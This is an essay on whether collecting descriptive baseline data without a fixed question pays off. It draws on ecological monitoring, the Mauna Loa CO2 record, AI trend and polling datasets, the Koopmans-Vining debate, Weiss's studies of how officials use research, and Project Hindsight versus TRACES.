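Their real cases are more persuasive than their numerical one, though mostly for a different reason. Tasmanian officials had run the same kind of night-time roadside driving survey since 1975, partly to monitor threatened species. When a facial cancer began killing Tasmanian devils, researchers used the counts to link the disease to the population's decline. A new study would have taken time, and researchers might have struggled to find uninfected populations to compare. In the eastern United States, property owners noticed that bats were dying, and existing bat counts then showed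 how quickly the populations were falling. Birdwatchers likewise reported that grassland birds were disappearing before an analysis of long-running bird surveys confirmed the decline.

In each of these cases, somebody noticed the problem by other means, and the old record showed how large it was. Baselines are best at this kind of measurement. Nobody needs to have foreseen the disease, and the survey doesn't need to have detected it first, but someone must have chosen roughly the right animals to count, which implies at least a vague idea of what might go wrong.

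Lindenmayer and Likens (2009), in *Adaptive monitoring*, take a position between the two camps. They want long-term programmes to start with tractable questions, a rigorous statistical design, a conceptual model of the ecosystem and a human need to know how it is changing. The questions and methods can then change as people learn more, as long as the record stays continuous. In *The science and application of ecological monitoring* (2010), they separate monitoring driven by questions from monitoring that a law or agency requires. Unlike Wintle and colleagues, they don't give an equation. Their proposal assumes that a good question can be found at the start, but the question can be scientific and needn't involve a management decision.

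Other ecologists thought this undervalued broad surveys. In 2010, Haughland and others published replies defending standardised long-term systems, whose comparable data can answer both present and later questions. In *Effective ecological monitoring requires a multi-scaled approach*, Sparrow, Edwards and colleagues (2019) recommended recognising targeted, surveillance and landscape monitoring as separate categories, and warned that sticking strictly to any one of them leads to poor programmes.

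The remaining disagreement is about how often broad records turn up something that a focused programme would have missed, and no one has good data on that. Everyone involved accepts that old records have sometimes been valuable, and no one defends collecting whatever is easy to collect.

### The carbon dioxide record and the programmes that failed

The most famous record of this kind tracks carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, began it in March 1958 as part of a research effort called the International Geophysical Year. The concentration was then about 315 parts per million, and it has since passed 420. Within a few years, Keeling's measurements showed a seasonal cycle and a steady rise from year to year. They became basic evidence in climate science and, much later, in climate policy.

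Keeling had trouble paying for the Mauna Loa measurements. Budget cuts interrupted them for about three months in 1964, leaving a gap in the record. In his memoir, *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth* (1998), he describes repeated struggles with funding agencies, where some officials regarded the work as routine monitoring rather than research. The US atmospheric agency NOAA began its own measurements at the same site in 1974, which made the record less dependent on Keeling's grants.

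Keeling had no policy decision in view, but he had a scientific reason for collecting his record. He wanted to know whether carbon dioxide from burning fuel builds up in the air or is absorbed by the oceans and plants. His record, which advocates of descriptive research like to cite, is therefore not a clear example of collecting data without a purpose. Lindenmayer and Likens could claim it as an example of monitoring driven by a question, and even Nichols and Williams make room for monitoring that tests scientific hypotheses before management begins.

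The record was also partly replaceable. Scientists have since measured past carbon dioxide in air bubbles trapped in Antarctic ice, and at some sites the results overlap with the direct measurements and agree closely. Without Keeling, people would still have learned about the long-term rise, but probably a couple of decades later. The ice could not have shown them the seasonal cycle at Mauna Loa, because air mixes for years before the ice seals it in. Much of the value of Keeling's early start therefore came from having the answer sooner and in more detail, which could still be worth a great deal for a problem that gets harder to fix every year.

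Keeling's record is also famous because it succeeded, which makes it a poor guide to what the next record will be worth. Failures are harder to find because people rarely write about records that went unused. Colin Legg and Laszlo Nagy titled a 2006 review *Why most conservation monitoring is, but need not be, a waste of time*. Wintle and colleagues, who are sympathetic to surveillance, concede that vast amounts of monitoring data are never analysed. Nichols and Williams report that US officials deciding which species to list as endangered considered the results of surveillance programmes and found them of little use. One reason is that broad surveys provide the least information about rare species, which most need protection.

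Lindenmayer and Likens, who looked at both failures and successes, write that many long-term programmes are ineffective or fail completely. Ecosystem Marketplace's *Monitoring*, an account of their book, describes an Australian study that failed because its questions and experimental design were poor. Poorly designed programmes tend to lead to arguments about what to measure, too much spending on infrastructure and badly managed data. Well-designed programmes also fail, sometimes because the money runs out or a key person leaves.

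None of this gives a failure rate, and without a full count of past programmes, both sides are arguing from examples. In the invented case above, one series in six has to prove useful for the group to break even. If a few records are as valuable as Keeling's, the group could break even with a far lower success rate, but the case for funding it would then depend on rare successes that nobody could predict.

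The failures do suggest some simple precautions. A programme whose data nobody analyses, that changes its methods carelessly or that depends on one person is unlikely to leave a usable baseline, however important its subject turns out to be. Funders can check for these problems without knowing how the record will be used.

### Which AI records disappear

Much of the record of AI can be collected later, because developers publish it and libraries keep it. For that part, the argument from irreversibility is weak. When Sevilla and Villalobos began collecting parameter counts, they could go back as far as 1952, because developers had published the figures in papers that still existed. Starting ten years earlier would have saved some work and perhaps a few lost details, but wouldn't have produced a very different dataset.

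The same goes for some measures of how people use AI. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* includes estimates of how many mathematics papers acknowledge help from AI. Epoch produced them by having AI models read the full text of preprints that mention AI. Anyone could repeat that count in 2030 for papers from 2023, but they could not recover the help that authors chose not to mention.

Epoch also obtained ChatGPT histories from 5,000 Americans who used the chatbot in 2026 and agreed to share them. The histories run from December 2022 to December 2025, so they cover a period before Epoch began collecting such data. But they leave out people who stopped using ChatGPT before 2026 and any conversations that users had deleted. The dataset can therefore show how people who still used ChatGPT in 2026 behaved in 2023, but not how many early users quit.

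When a company retires a model that ran only on its own servers, outsiders can no longer test it. They still have its old benchmark scores, but they can't run newer benchmarks on it or check whether a surprising score was a mistake. Models with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training) don't have this problem, because anyone with a copy can run them again. For a closed model, researchers can save a large and varied set of its answers before the company withdraws it. This costs little and lets later researchers grade the answers in new ways, though they can't ask new questions.

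The details of undisclosed training runs may survive in a company's files, and the company could release them years later or a court could demand them. Until then, outsiders have to infer the numbers, as Epoch did for Gemini Ultra. A rough estimate may be good enough for a trend line that spans many orders of magnitude, but it is much less useful for deciding whether one model exceeded a legal threshold. Early collection helps here mainly by preserving evidence that tends to vanish, such as staff memories and web pages that companies later edit.

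What people thought or experienced before a release is the clearest case of a record that can't be rebuilt. A pollster can ask people in 2027 how they felt about AI in 2022, but what has happened since will affect their answers. Several organisations have only recently started to collect attitudes. Reuters and Ipsos began asking whether AI has a negative effect on society in March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In September, 39% said that it did, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so a three-point change could easily be chance. The series may become informative as it grows, but it can't show how people would have answered before ChatGPT.

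The AI company Anthropic also plans to repeat its survey of public attitudes regularly to track changes as models improve. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that 51,993 Americans answered the first round in late 2025. A sample of that size allows comparisons between states and small groups, but it doesn't make up for the lack of data from the years before the survey began.

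### Keeping the polls comparable

A baseline is only useful if later measurements are comparable with it, and Epoch AI's polls of American adults show how easily comparability is lost. For *Polling on AI usage* (2025), Blue Rose Research surveyed 5,660 people online in November and December and weighted the answers to represent registered voters. For the March edition of *Polling on AI usage* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 2,021 people from a panel it had recruited by randomly sampling addresses, with the answers weighted to represent all adults. If reported use differs between these polls, part of the difference may come from the change of pollster, panel and population.

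In October 2026, Epoch began a monthly tracker with a fixed set of core questions. The October edition of *Polling on AI usage* (2026), with 2,015 respondents, lists how the questions differ from those in March and July. Respondents now report on the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week". The highest option for how many days they used AI is now "5 or more days". A single question about who paid for the AI services people use at work replaces a separate question for each service. Epoch warns that changes in wording may affect how people report their use across waves.

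Some of these changes harm comparisons over time more than others. Analysts can deal with the shorter scale by merging the top categories in the earlier data, though they can't split the new category to recover the old ones. The payment question is harder to match, since nobody knows how someone who gave different answers for different services would have answered the combined question. Some people may take "past week" to mean the current calendar week, and the effect of that is unknown. The usual remedy is to give half the sample the old wording and half the new wording for one wave, and measure the difference. The drawbacks are minor compared with a break in the series.

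Mistakes in analysis are easier to fix than gaps in data collection. In August, Epoch recalculated the error ranges for its March poll because the old method could produce negative values for small groups. It had kept the individual answers, so it could redo the calculation. But it can't go back and ask people in March the questions from October.

The polls have already provided a baseline for checking whether more capable models would lead to a wave of attacks on the public, as many people feared. Falkman Olsson and Edelman (2026), in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compare Epoch's polls from June and September 2026 and find no detectable increase in the share of adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5. Without the June poll, there would have been nothing to compare September's figure with, and people on either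 side could have cited it as support.

The finding is weaker than it may sound, because a poll of this kind can detect only a fairly large change. If 2,000 people answered each poll and 10% of them reported an incident, a rise of less than about two percentage points, or roughly five million American adults, could easily be due to chance. The poll also can't show whether AI played a part in any particular incident, and an attack on a power company or a bank might not appear in it.

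June was also rather late to start, because Anthropic had announced in April that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Researchers can get an earlier baseline from data that others collected for their own reasons. Epoch AI (2026) used the public list of known software vulnerabilities and found that notable organisations had published about 1,550 serious ones in June, more than three times the monthly record before the April announcement. The increase doesn't contradict the flat rate of incidents, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun using their models to find flaws so that defenders could fix them first.

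Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) provides another starting point. Its surveys have repeated some questions since 2022. In the latest large survey, of 4,682 adults between March 13 and April 10, 2026, 17% said they had lost money to a digital scam at some time. Researchers can't extend that series with Epoch's figures because the two organisations define an incident differently. But they could repeat Consumer Reports' questions word for word and compare the answers with those given before most people could use the new models.

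## Whether description without a theory or a question produces knowledge

Even an accurate and unbroken record may teach people little if it covers the wrong things. In the best-known version of this objection, the economist Koopmans (1947) argued in *Measurement Without Theory* that researchers who collect data without a theory have no good way to decide what to collect, and can't tell from their results what a policy would do.

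He was reviewing *Measuring Business Cycles* (1946), by Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which compiled long statistical series on the US economy. For each series, such as pig iron production, Burns and Mitchell marked the peaks and troughs, divided every cycle into stages, and expressed each stage as a percentage of the cycle's average. They then calculated how long the rises and falls lasted, how large they were, and how closely they followed those of the wider economy. They wanted to observe past cycles as closely as they could "before making a fresh attempt to explain them".

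Koopmans accepted that measuring first and explaining later can succeed. Tycho Brahe spent years measuring the positions of the planets, Johannes Kepler found simple laws in the measurements, and Isaac Newton later explained those laws by gravity. But Newton also had Galileo's experiments, and nobody can experiment on a whole economy. Unlike Kepler, economists have some knowledge of the causes behind their data, because they know something about why people buy, sell and invest, and Koopmans thought they should use that knowledge from the start.

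### Koopmans's case against collecting first

Nobody can record everything, so researchers have to pick the variables that matter. Koopmans argued that this choice requires a theory, because which variables matter depends on what causes booms and slumps and how they affect people. The later chapters of Burns and Mitchell's book relied on seven series, including orders for railway freight cars and the number of shares traded. They justified the selection in a few lines, saying that theoretical studies stressed these activities and that the records covered a long period. Koopmans replied that large swings in one of the seven, the interest rate on short-term loans, might hardly matter if employment stayed steady.

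Fucidji and Neris, in *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell’s Economic Methodology*, call this criticism unjust because Burns and Mitchell had chosen their series after studying nine theories of the business cycle. That is a reasonable defence of the book, but it doesn't show that anyone can choose well without a theory. The theory can be rough, though. Sevilla and Villalobos began with parameter counts because these were easy to collect, and a reader with a view about how models work suggested compute instead.

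Koopmans also argued that a pattern in the data is a poor guide to policy if nobody has traced it to its causes. He called such a pattern "an instrument of unknown reliability". Economic figures result from many things, such as how consumers spend, how firms invest and what the law allows. A pattern will last as long as all of these stay the same, but a new policy changes at least one of them.

Uneasy Money's *T. C. Koopmans Demolishes the Phillips Curve as a Guide to Policy* applies this argument to the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower. Some economists thought a government could choose among the combinations of inflation and unemployment on the curve, but in the 1970s the two rose together in many countries.

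Descriptions of training compute have the same problem. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year because companies spend 3.6 times as much each year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing. A government considers a rule that would stop computing from getting cheaper. If companies kept to their planned budgets, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. If they were aiming for a certain amount of compute, they would spend more, and it would still grow fivefold. If large models became unprofitable without cheaper computing, growth could fall far below 3.6-fold.

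The record of past growth fits all three possibilities, however precise it is. Choosing between them requires finding out how companies set their budgets, perhaps from interviews or from how they responded to past price changes.

Koopmans also argued that theory lets researchers learn more from the same data. Burns and Mitchell had looked for changes in business cycles over a period of great economic change, and were surprised to find only faint traces among large random differences. Koopmans suspected their measures were too weak. Many years of monthly figures contain only a few cycles, so comparing whole cycles wastes much of the information. A model of how chance events affect the economy could use every month's figures. He admitted that the results would be only as good as the model's assumptions, which researchers often can't check on the same data.

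He also noticed that the method could create a pattern. A peak is a high point in the series, so random upward jumps tend to fall at the peaks and make the average peak look sharper than it should. The best AI score at a given date has a similar bias because it is the highest of many noisy scores, so it tends to overstate how good the leading model is. It could rise just because researchers had tested more models of the same quality. Combining many benchmarks, as the ECI does, should reduce this bias but probably doesn't remove it.

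### Vining's reply

Rutledge Vining, a junior member of the NBER's research staff, answered Koopmans in 1949. As Fucidji and Neris recount, he said that Koopmans was judging Burns and Mitchell by methods for testing hypotheses, when they were looking for hypotheses. Somebody has to think of a hypothesis before anyone can test it, and in a new field people often find one by sorting and comparing facts. Vining assumed that a good observer has some framework in mind, but he denied that it had to be Koopmans's, which nobody had yet shown to work.

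Vining also doubted that economists could explain the whole economy from the motives of individuals. An aggregate might behave in ways that nobody could deduce from its parts, so describing the aggregate first might be better. The growth of training compute could be an example, since Sevilla could not easily explain its smoothness from the plans of individual companies.

In his answer, Koopmans compared people in an economy to molecules in a gas. Physicists can't ask molecules what they are doing, but economists can ask people, so he saw no reason to ignore what is known about individual behaviour. He also insisted on clearly stating the alternatives to a hypothesis, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it is better than they are.

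Koopmans did concede some doubt about whether every search for hypotheses amounts to choosing from a list fixed in advance. According to *Edmond Malinvaud and the Problem of Statistical Induction* (Armatte, Cot and colleagues, 2017), the econometrician Edmond Malinvaud later took this as agreement with Vining. But Koopmans conceded less than that, because he didn't say that the search could do without theory. His doubt still leaves room for records that lead people to consider possibilities missing from their lists.

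Vining's reply justifies exploration as a way of finding hypotheses, but not of confirming them. If a researcher finds a pattern by searching a dataset, the same dataset will seem to support it. Koopmans had warned in 1941 that people can often get a good fit by picking a few variables and giving them suitable weights. Researchers usually address this by checking the pattern on data they didn't search.

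Koopmans's own research group, the Cowles Commission, built mathematical models of the economy and soon faced a test of this kind. His colleague Carl Christ revised one of its models, built by Lawrence Klein, and used it to predict figures for 1948. Dimand and Rivot (2020) report in *The Cowles Commission and the Emerging Chicago School* that the revised model did no better than a naive model, a simple rule such as assuming that this year's figures will match last year's. Milton Friedman concluded that only "pure faith" supported the claim that the model could predict the effects of policy.

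Friedman wasn't neutral, because he had studied under Burns and Mitchell and expected the Cowles models to fail. One year's forecasts from one model are also weak evidence about theory in general. The result still supports Vining's complaint that Koopmans wanted everyone to adopt an unproven method. But it doesn't show that description can guide policy, because a naive rule can't predict the effect of a new policy either.

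Economists never fully settled the matter. Dimand and Rivot note that later macroeconomists built models from individual choices, much as Koopmans had wanted, while Christopher Sims returned in 1980 to analysing economic series without much prior theory. Even with Sims's methods, economists have to add assumptions about what causes what to estimate a policy's effect.

### Choosing among true statements

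Koopmans wanted a theory of causes to guide the choice of what to record. Sen (1980), in *Description as choice*, agreed that description needs a standard of selection, but allowed for standards other than a causal theory. He argued that there are far more true statements about any subject than anyone could write down, so a person describing it has to select some of them. Being true can't be the standard, because all the statements are true, and the person therefore needs some idea of what is relevant.

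What is relevant depends on what the description is for. It may be for prediction or policy, but people also describe things because they find them interesting. Many readers want to know whether people can recognise AI-generated images, for example, even if the answer won't affect anything they do. Sen's argument therefore allows for descriptive work without a decision in view, but a funder can't use it to decide which interests are worth paying for.

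Sevilla and colleagues published their full table, which leaves part of the selection to readers. But they still had to decide which columns to include and which AI systems were notable enough to list, and no later analysis of the table can recover what they left out.

*Mere Description* (Gerring 2012) argues that political scientists should treat description as a task in its own right, not only as preparation for causal analysis. One reason to agree is that a researcher who collects data for a single causal theory may record only what that theory requires, so that people with a rival theory have to collect new data.

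Description can also be good or bad by its own standards. *The Structure of Description* (2019) divides description into stages, each with its own problem of inference, and proposes criteria for judging how well a researcher handles these problems. Readers of an AI index, for instance, can ask whether the scores are accurate, whether the tests fairly sample what models do, and whether the result should be called "capability". None of these questions requires a theory of what makes models improve.

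The last one does involve some theory, however. The ECI gives each model one number, which assumes that a single scale can usefully represent capability. Koopmans made the same point about the general business cycle to which Burns and Mitchell compared each series. He likened it to the psychologist Charles Spearman's hypothesis that a single mental factor is common to all abilities. He thought the assumption might be a good first approximation, like Kepler's early belief that planets move in circles, but that it was still an assumption.

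### Exploring by experiment

The historian of science Friedrich Steinle gives perhaps the best evidence that people can gain knowledge before they have a theory. In *Entering New Fields* (1997), he describes "exploratory experimentation". Scientists in a new field may lack even the concepts to state a hypothesis. They vary the conditions of an experiment one after another to find which ones an effect depends on, and look for rules and terms that summarise the results.

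Charles Dufay's work on electricity in the 1730s, which Steinle has studied, shows how description without a theory can produce knowledge. Dufay electrified many materials by rubbing them and found that charged objects sometimes attracted and sometimes repelled each other. He concluded that there were two kinds of electricity, one typical of glass and the other of resin, and that objects with the same kind repel each other while objects with different kinds attract. He didn't know what electricity was, but people could use his rule to predict new cases, and it outlasted several later theories.

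Steinle's argument applies better to testing models than to compiling training runs, because Dufay could choose what to rub, and Epoch has no such control over how companies train their models. A tester can change the instructions, the tools or the time allowed, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the score changes. In a table of training runs, the models with more compute usually also have newer algorithms, better data and larger teams, so a reader can see that compute and scores rise together but will struggle to isolate the effect of compute.

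### From a record to a question

The study of training compute shows how collecting data can lead to questions that nobody had asked at the start. A single steady trend didn't fit Sevilla and colleagues' figures, so they split the data at about 2010. The very large models from late 2015 onwards then stood out, because they used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others from the same period. This raised the questions of why a few companies had begun to train at such a large scale and whether the rest would follow.

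"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" names the periods before and after 2010 for the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The names come from the history of the field and can't be inferred from the compute figures. The figures show that growth in training compute sped up around the time researchers took up deep learning, but not that deep learning was the reason.

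Later figures also give some reason to doubt the trend for the largest models. A doubling time of 10 months means growth of 2.3-fold a year, but compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups are defined differently, but it suggests that the slower growth was temporary or that the largest models were never a natural group. The original finding may have been an accurate summary of the data but a poor guide to later growth.

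In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. Epoch's later estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The two periods overlap, but the faster pace doesn't seem to have ended soon after Epoch noticed it.

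The date of the bend is less certain than the change in pace. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, and only a few models set a new record each year, so a small change in the data could move the bend by months. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the change in pace, but the first one came out five months after the bend. The estimated date might be off, or something else might have sped up progress first.

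The slower progress of models without reasoning training fits the explanation, but we would also see it if companies had put their best data and most of their money into reasoning models. A better test would compare models that differ only in whether they had reasoning training, and developers are in the best position to run it.

Whether progress sped up depends partly on the scale. Nobody can show that a gain from 120 to 130 on the ECI is the same amount of progress as a gain from 150 to 160. If the second gain were smaller, some of the acceleration would disappear. It therefore helps to compare the ECI with a measure built differently, such as METR's time horizon, which has also grown faster in recent years. The two measures cover many of the same models, so they aren't fully independent.

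### Three doubling times from one table

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for the time horizon at a 50% success rate. They differ only in the starting date.

| Starting date | Doubling time | Growth per year | What someone assumes by extending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold | The long-run average is a better guide than the recent pace |
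| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | Models from before 2023 are no longer informative about the pace |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | Whatever made growth faster from 2024 will last |

If the time horizon had grown at a constant rate, the three figures would be about the same. The shorter doubling times for later starting dates suggest that growth sped up. They can't show whether the growth rate jumped in 2024 or rose gradually, since either would produce this pattern. The period since 2024 also contains the fewest models, so one unusual result can change that figure the most.

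In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A cut of that size would reduce Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes in the January table to 256. The effect on the doubling time is much smaller. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, and at 89 days per doubling there are about eight doublings in two years, so the cut would lengthen the doubling time to roughly 93 days if it applied only at the end of the period. The choice of starting date changes the doubling time by a factor of more than two, and correcting the measurements does not determine which date to use.

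Someone writing a history of AI since 2019 can use the 196-day figure. Someone who wants to know whether growth sped up should compare periods that don't overlap, such as 2019 to 2023 and 2024 onwards, because each of METR's longer periods includes the shorter ones. Someone planning for next year has to judge why growth has been fast and whether the cause will persist. Someone preparing for the worst might use 89 days even if she doubts that pace will continue. But a reader with no question has no grounds for choosing among the three figures, and averaging them wouldn't answer any of these questions.

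### What exploration can establish

Without a theory of causes, careful researchers can establish how much of something there was, how it changed over a stated period, and which cases don't fit the pattern. They can also refute general claims. Sevilla and colleagues undermined the claim that compute was doubling every 3.4 months by collecting a larger dataset, and they didn't need to explain why companies were buying more chips. Testers who can vary the conditions themselves can also show that a particular change raises or lowers a model's score.

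A claim that a trend will continue needs at least a check on new data, because the analyst may have chosen the period, or the point where the trend bends, after seeing the results. A claim about what a policy would do needs more, because a trend may hold in new data for years under the old policy and break down as soon as companies respond to the new one.

Dimand and Rivot report that Friedman wanted the Cowles Commission to say in advance what results would count as failure. Descriptive researchers can do the same for a trend. The best ECI score should rise by about 14 points over the next year if the faster pace lasts, and by about 8 if progress has returned to its old pace. Epoch could publish both numbers now, with error ranges, and say which results would lead it to drop the claim that progress has permanently sped up.

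## How findings that were aimed at no decision come to be used

In the 1970s, researchers began to study what governments do with research, mostly by asking officials. For *The Use of Social Science Knowledge in Policy Decisions at the National Level* (1975), Nathan Caplan, Andrea Morrison and Russell Stambaugh interviewed 204 senior officials in the US executive branch. They asked the officials for cases where they had used social science in their policy work, and collected 575, nearly three per official.

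In *The Two-Communities Theory and Knowledge Utilization* (1979), Caplan wrote that when officials applied findings directly, they did so mainly on routine matters, such as running their own agencies. On larger policy questions, they combined research with everything else they knew, and it was hard to say what any one study had contributed. They also tended to reject findings that contradicted their beliefs or were politically awkward.

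The interviews can't show how much research went unused, because Caplan's team started from what officials remembered using. They also can't show whether the officials would have acted differently without that research, and some officials may have exaggerated their use of it to seem well informed.

Researchers now call the two kinds of use instrumental and conceptual. In instrumental use, a finding is used to make a particular decision, while in conceptual use it changes how people understand a problem, without being tied to any single decision. Romsdahl (2005), in *When Do Environmental Decision Makers Use Social Science?*, also calls the conceptual role "enlightenment", a term the sociologist Carol Weiss did much to popularise. Conaway, who has worked on connecting research with education policy, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental.

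### What Weiss heard from mental health officials

Weiss and two colleagues interviewed 155 senior officials at federal, state and local mental health agencies in the United States. They asked whether and how the officials consciously used social science research to make decisions at work. Weiss (1980) sorts the answers into five groups in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion*.

| Answer | Share of officials |
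|---|---|
| Never used research | 11% |
| Did not use it consciously | 22% |
| Used it, but described no way of using it | 10% |
| Used it, and described general uses | 50% |
| Used it, and described specific uses | 7% |

Only about 11 people could describe a specific use, even though the interviewers pressed them for examples in a way "verging on nagging". In the clearest case, a federal official said that data showing most alcoholics could be treated as outpatients had led his institute to emphasize outpatient care more.

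The general uses were much vaguer. Officials said research helped them keep up with their field, set priorities or feel surer of their plans, and some admitted they looked for studies to support a position they already held. A few of these uses involved plain description, as when one official relied on social and demographic figures for the area a new mental health centre would serve.

Many of those who said they didn't consciously use research still thought it had affected them. One said that reading "becomes a part of your experience". Weiss calls this "knowledge creep". She also argues that many policies are made without a clear moment of decision. Staff in several offices each take small steps, based on what they know at the time, and the steps add up to a policy that somebody may formally approve later.

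If she is right, Filan's question is harder to answer than it sounds, because it assumes that there is a decision to point to. The value-of-information formula can still add up the gains from many small choices, but only if the finding changes some of them. So conceptual use still has to affect what people do to have value, at least for someone who values information only for its effect on choices, but the effect is harder to trace.

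The main weakness of Weiss's evidence is that an official who says research has shaped his thinking in ways he can't identify would probably say the same if it had made no difference. Weiss rejects the possibility that these answers were merely polite, because the rest of the interviews persuaded her that the officials were sincere. They probably were, but they could still be wrong about what influenced them. To find out whether they were right, researchers would need to compare them with similar officials who hadn't seen the research.

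Weiss warned that enlightenment can spread invalid ideas as well as valid ones, according to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. People who have forgotten where an idea came from won't notice when someone corrects the source. A reader who learned in 2018 of OpenAI's estimate that training compute doubles every 3.4 months may still believe it, without remembering the blog post that she could check.

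### Which findings officials thought they would use

Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas used the same 155 officials to study what makes research seem useful. They chose 50 studies that the National Institute of Mental Health had funded and reduced each to a two-page summary of its question, methods, findings and implications. They gave the officials summaries that matched their jobs, and asked them to rate the studies on a list of characteristics and to say whether they would be likely to rely on the findings if the issue came up.

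In *Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980), Weiss and Bucuvalas conclude that the officials they studied judged research by whether it was believable and whether it was useful. The officials believed a study if its methods were good or if it agreed with what they already knew, and they cared more about the methods when the results were unexpected. They found a study useful if it gave clear directions for action or challenged current policy.

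Weiss had not expected a challenge to the status quo to help. She had thought officials would strongly prefer research that fitted their beliefs, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, notes from a class where she was the guest speaker. But officials didn't see a study as news if it only confirmed what everyone thought. When a study undermined accepted ideas, they wanted time to rethink and didn't expect to change what they were doing immediately.

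This is encouraging for descriptive research, which rarely includes recommendations but can show that people are wrong about the facts. The result is limited, though, because Weiss and Bucuvalas asked about likely use rather than actual use. Telling an interviewer that you would rely on a study that criticises your agency is much easier than relying on it when colleagues and voters like the existing policy.

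Weiss later studied a case of this kind, DARE, a programme in which uniformed police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs. At its height, between 60% and 80% of school districts ran it. In randomised evaluations, pupils who took the programme were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers than pupils who didn't, but the districts kept running it.

To find out why, Weiss and her colleagues interviewed decision makers in 16 districts, four in each of four states where such an evaluation had taken place. Some said they had never expected an hour a week to change what teenagers did years later. They valued the programme because children and police officers got to know each other. Others trusted their own experience of the programme more than the evaluations. About eight years after the first negative results, many of the districts had cut DARE back or dropped it, partly because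 teenage drug use no longer seemed to be a crisis.

The districts that kept DARE for the sake of police relations weren't necessarily ignoring the evidence, since the evaluators had measured drug use, not police relations. A finding can be correct, well known and relevant to a decision and still not change it, because the people deciding have other aims.

Weiss also found less enlightenment in the US Congress than in government agencies. In the class, she estimated that members spend about ten minutes a day reading. They relied on staff, conversations and lobbyists, and most often used research to support positions they already held. Her results for mental health officials may therefore be too optimistic if applied to legislators, since many of those officials were specialists who read research as part of their work.

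### Tracing inventions back to their sources

Another way to study use is to start with something that worked and look for the research behind it. The US Department of Defense did this in the 1960s with Project Hindsight. The *Project HINDSIGHT Final Report* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covers 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft.

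A team of specialists spent about three months on each system. They compared it with an older system that did roughly the same job, picked out the science and technology that only the newer one used, and traced these improvements back to "events". An event was a new idea together with the work that tested it. The teams identified 710 events, 61% of which had a specific weapon requirement as their goal.

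Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Only 0.3%, about two events, came from undirected research, meaning science done to expand knowledge without an assigned problem. Many readers took this as evidence that undirected research contributed almost nothing to weapons.

The US National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected research, paid for a study that seemed to show the opposite. In *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute traced the history of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder. About 70% of the events it identified were "non-mission" research, which it defined as a search for knowledge without special regard for its application.

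The physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps did something similar for medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked specialists to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, then selected 529 key articles that had made these advances possible. Of these articles, 41% reported work that had no clinical aim at the time. Comroe and Dripps counted work as clinical if the author even briefly mentioned an interest in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, a broad definition that tends to lower the share counted as non-clinical.

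| Study | Starting point | How far back it went | Share from research without a practical aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 20 military systems | About 1945 | 0.3% of events |
| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | The 1850s | About 70% of events |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 medical advances | No fixed limit | 41% of key articles |

The most common explanation for the disagreement between Hindsight and TRACES is the time window. The Hindsight teams looked only at work done after the Second World War. Directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon system, but some undirected research took 20 years or more, and much of that slower work fell outside the window. In TRACES, non-mission research was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation.

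However, a rough calculation shows that the window can't explain the whole gap. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the events from research with a specific application in mind occurred at least 20 years before the innovation. If the teams had ignored all of these, non-mission research would have fallen from 70 to 21 of every 100 original events, and research with an application in mind from 20 to about 12. The other 10 were development work, which I assume was all recent. That leaves 43 events, 48% of which would be non-mission. A ten-year window would lower the share to about 37%, still far above 0.3%.

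The definition of an event probably matters at least as much. The Hindsight teams compared each weapon with its predecessor, so they excluded any knowledge that both used. Physics that a missile shared with the one it replaced, for example, didn't count. The teams also gave every event the same weight, so the invention of the transistor counted for no more than a better torpedo component.

TRACES, by contrast, counted research as mission-oriented only if it served a specific application, so work with a broad practical purpose could be classed as non-mission. Each team also classified its own events without a detailed common standard. The same piece of research, such as a demonstration of a new material, might be non-mission science in TRACES and technology in Hindsight.

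The choice of cases also affected the results. Improving an existing missile mostly takes engineering, whereas a new kind of product like the contraceptive pill is more likely to depend on recent discoveries about how something works. A group could therefore strengthen the case for undirected research by choosing new products, or for directed research by choosing upgrades.

Both sponsors had an interest in the answer. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit an objective analysis. His criticism of TRACES is partly justified, but he overstates Hindsight's objectivity, since the Department of Defense was evaluating its own spending. The final Hindsight report made more careful claims than many of the people who cited it did, and its preface states that the study did not examine the role of basic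 science.

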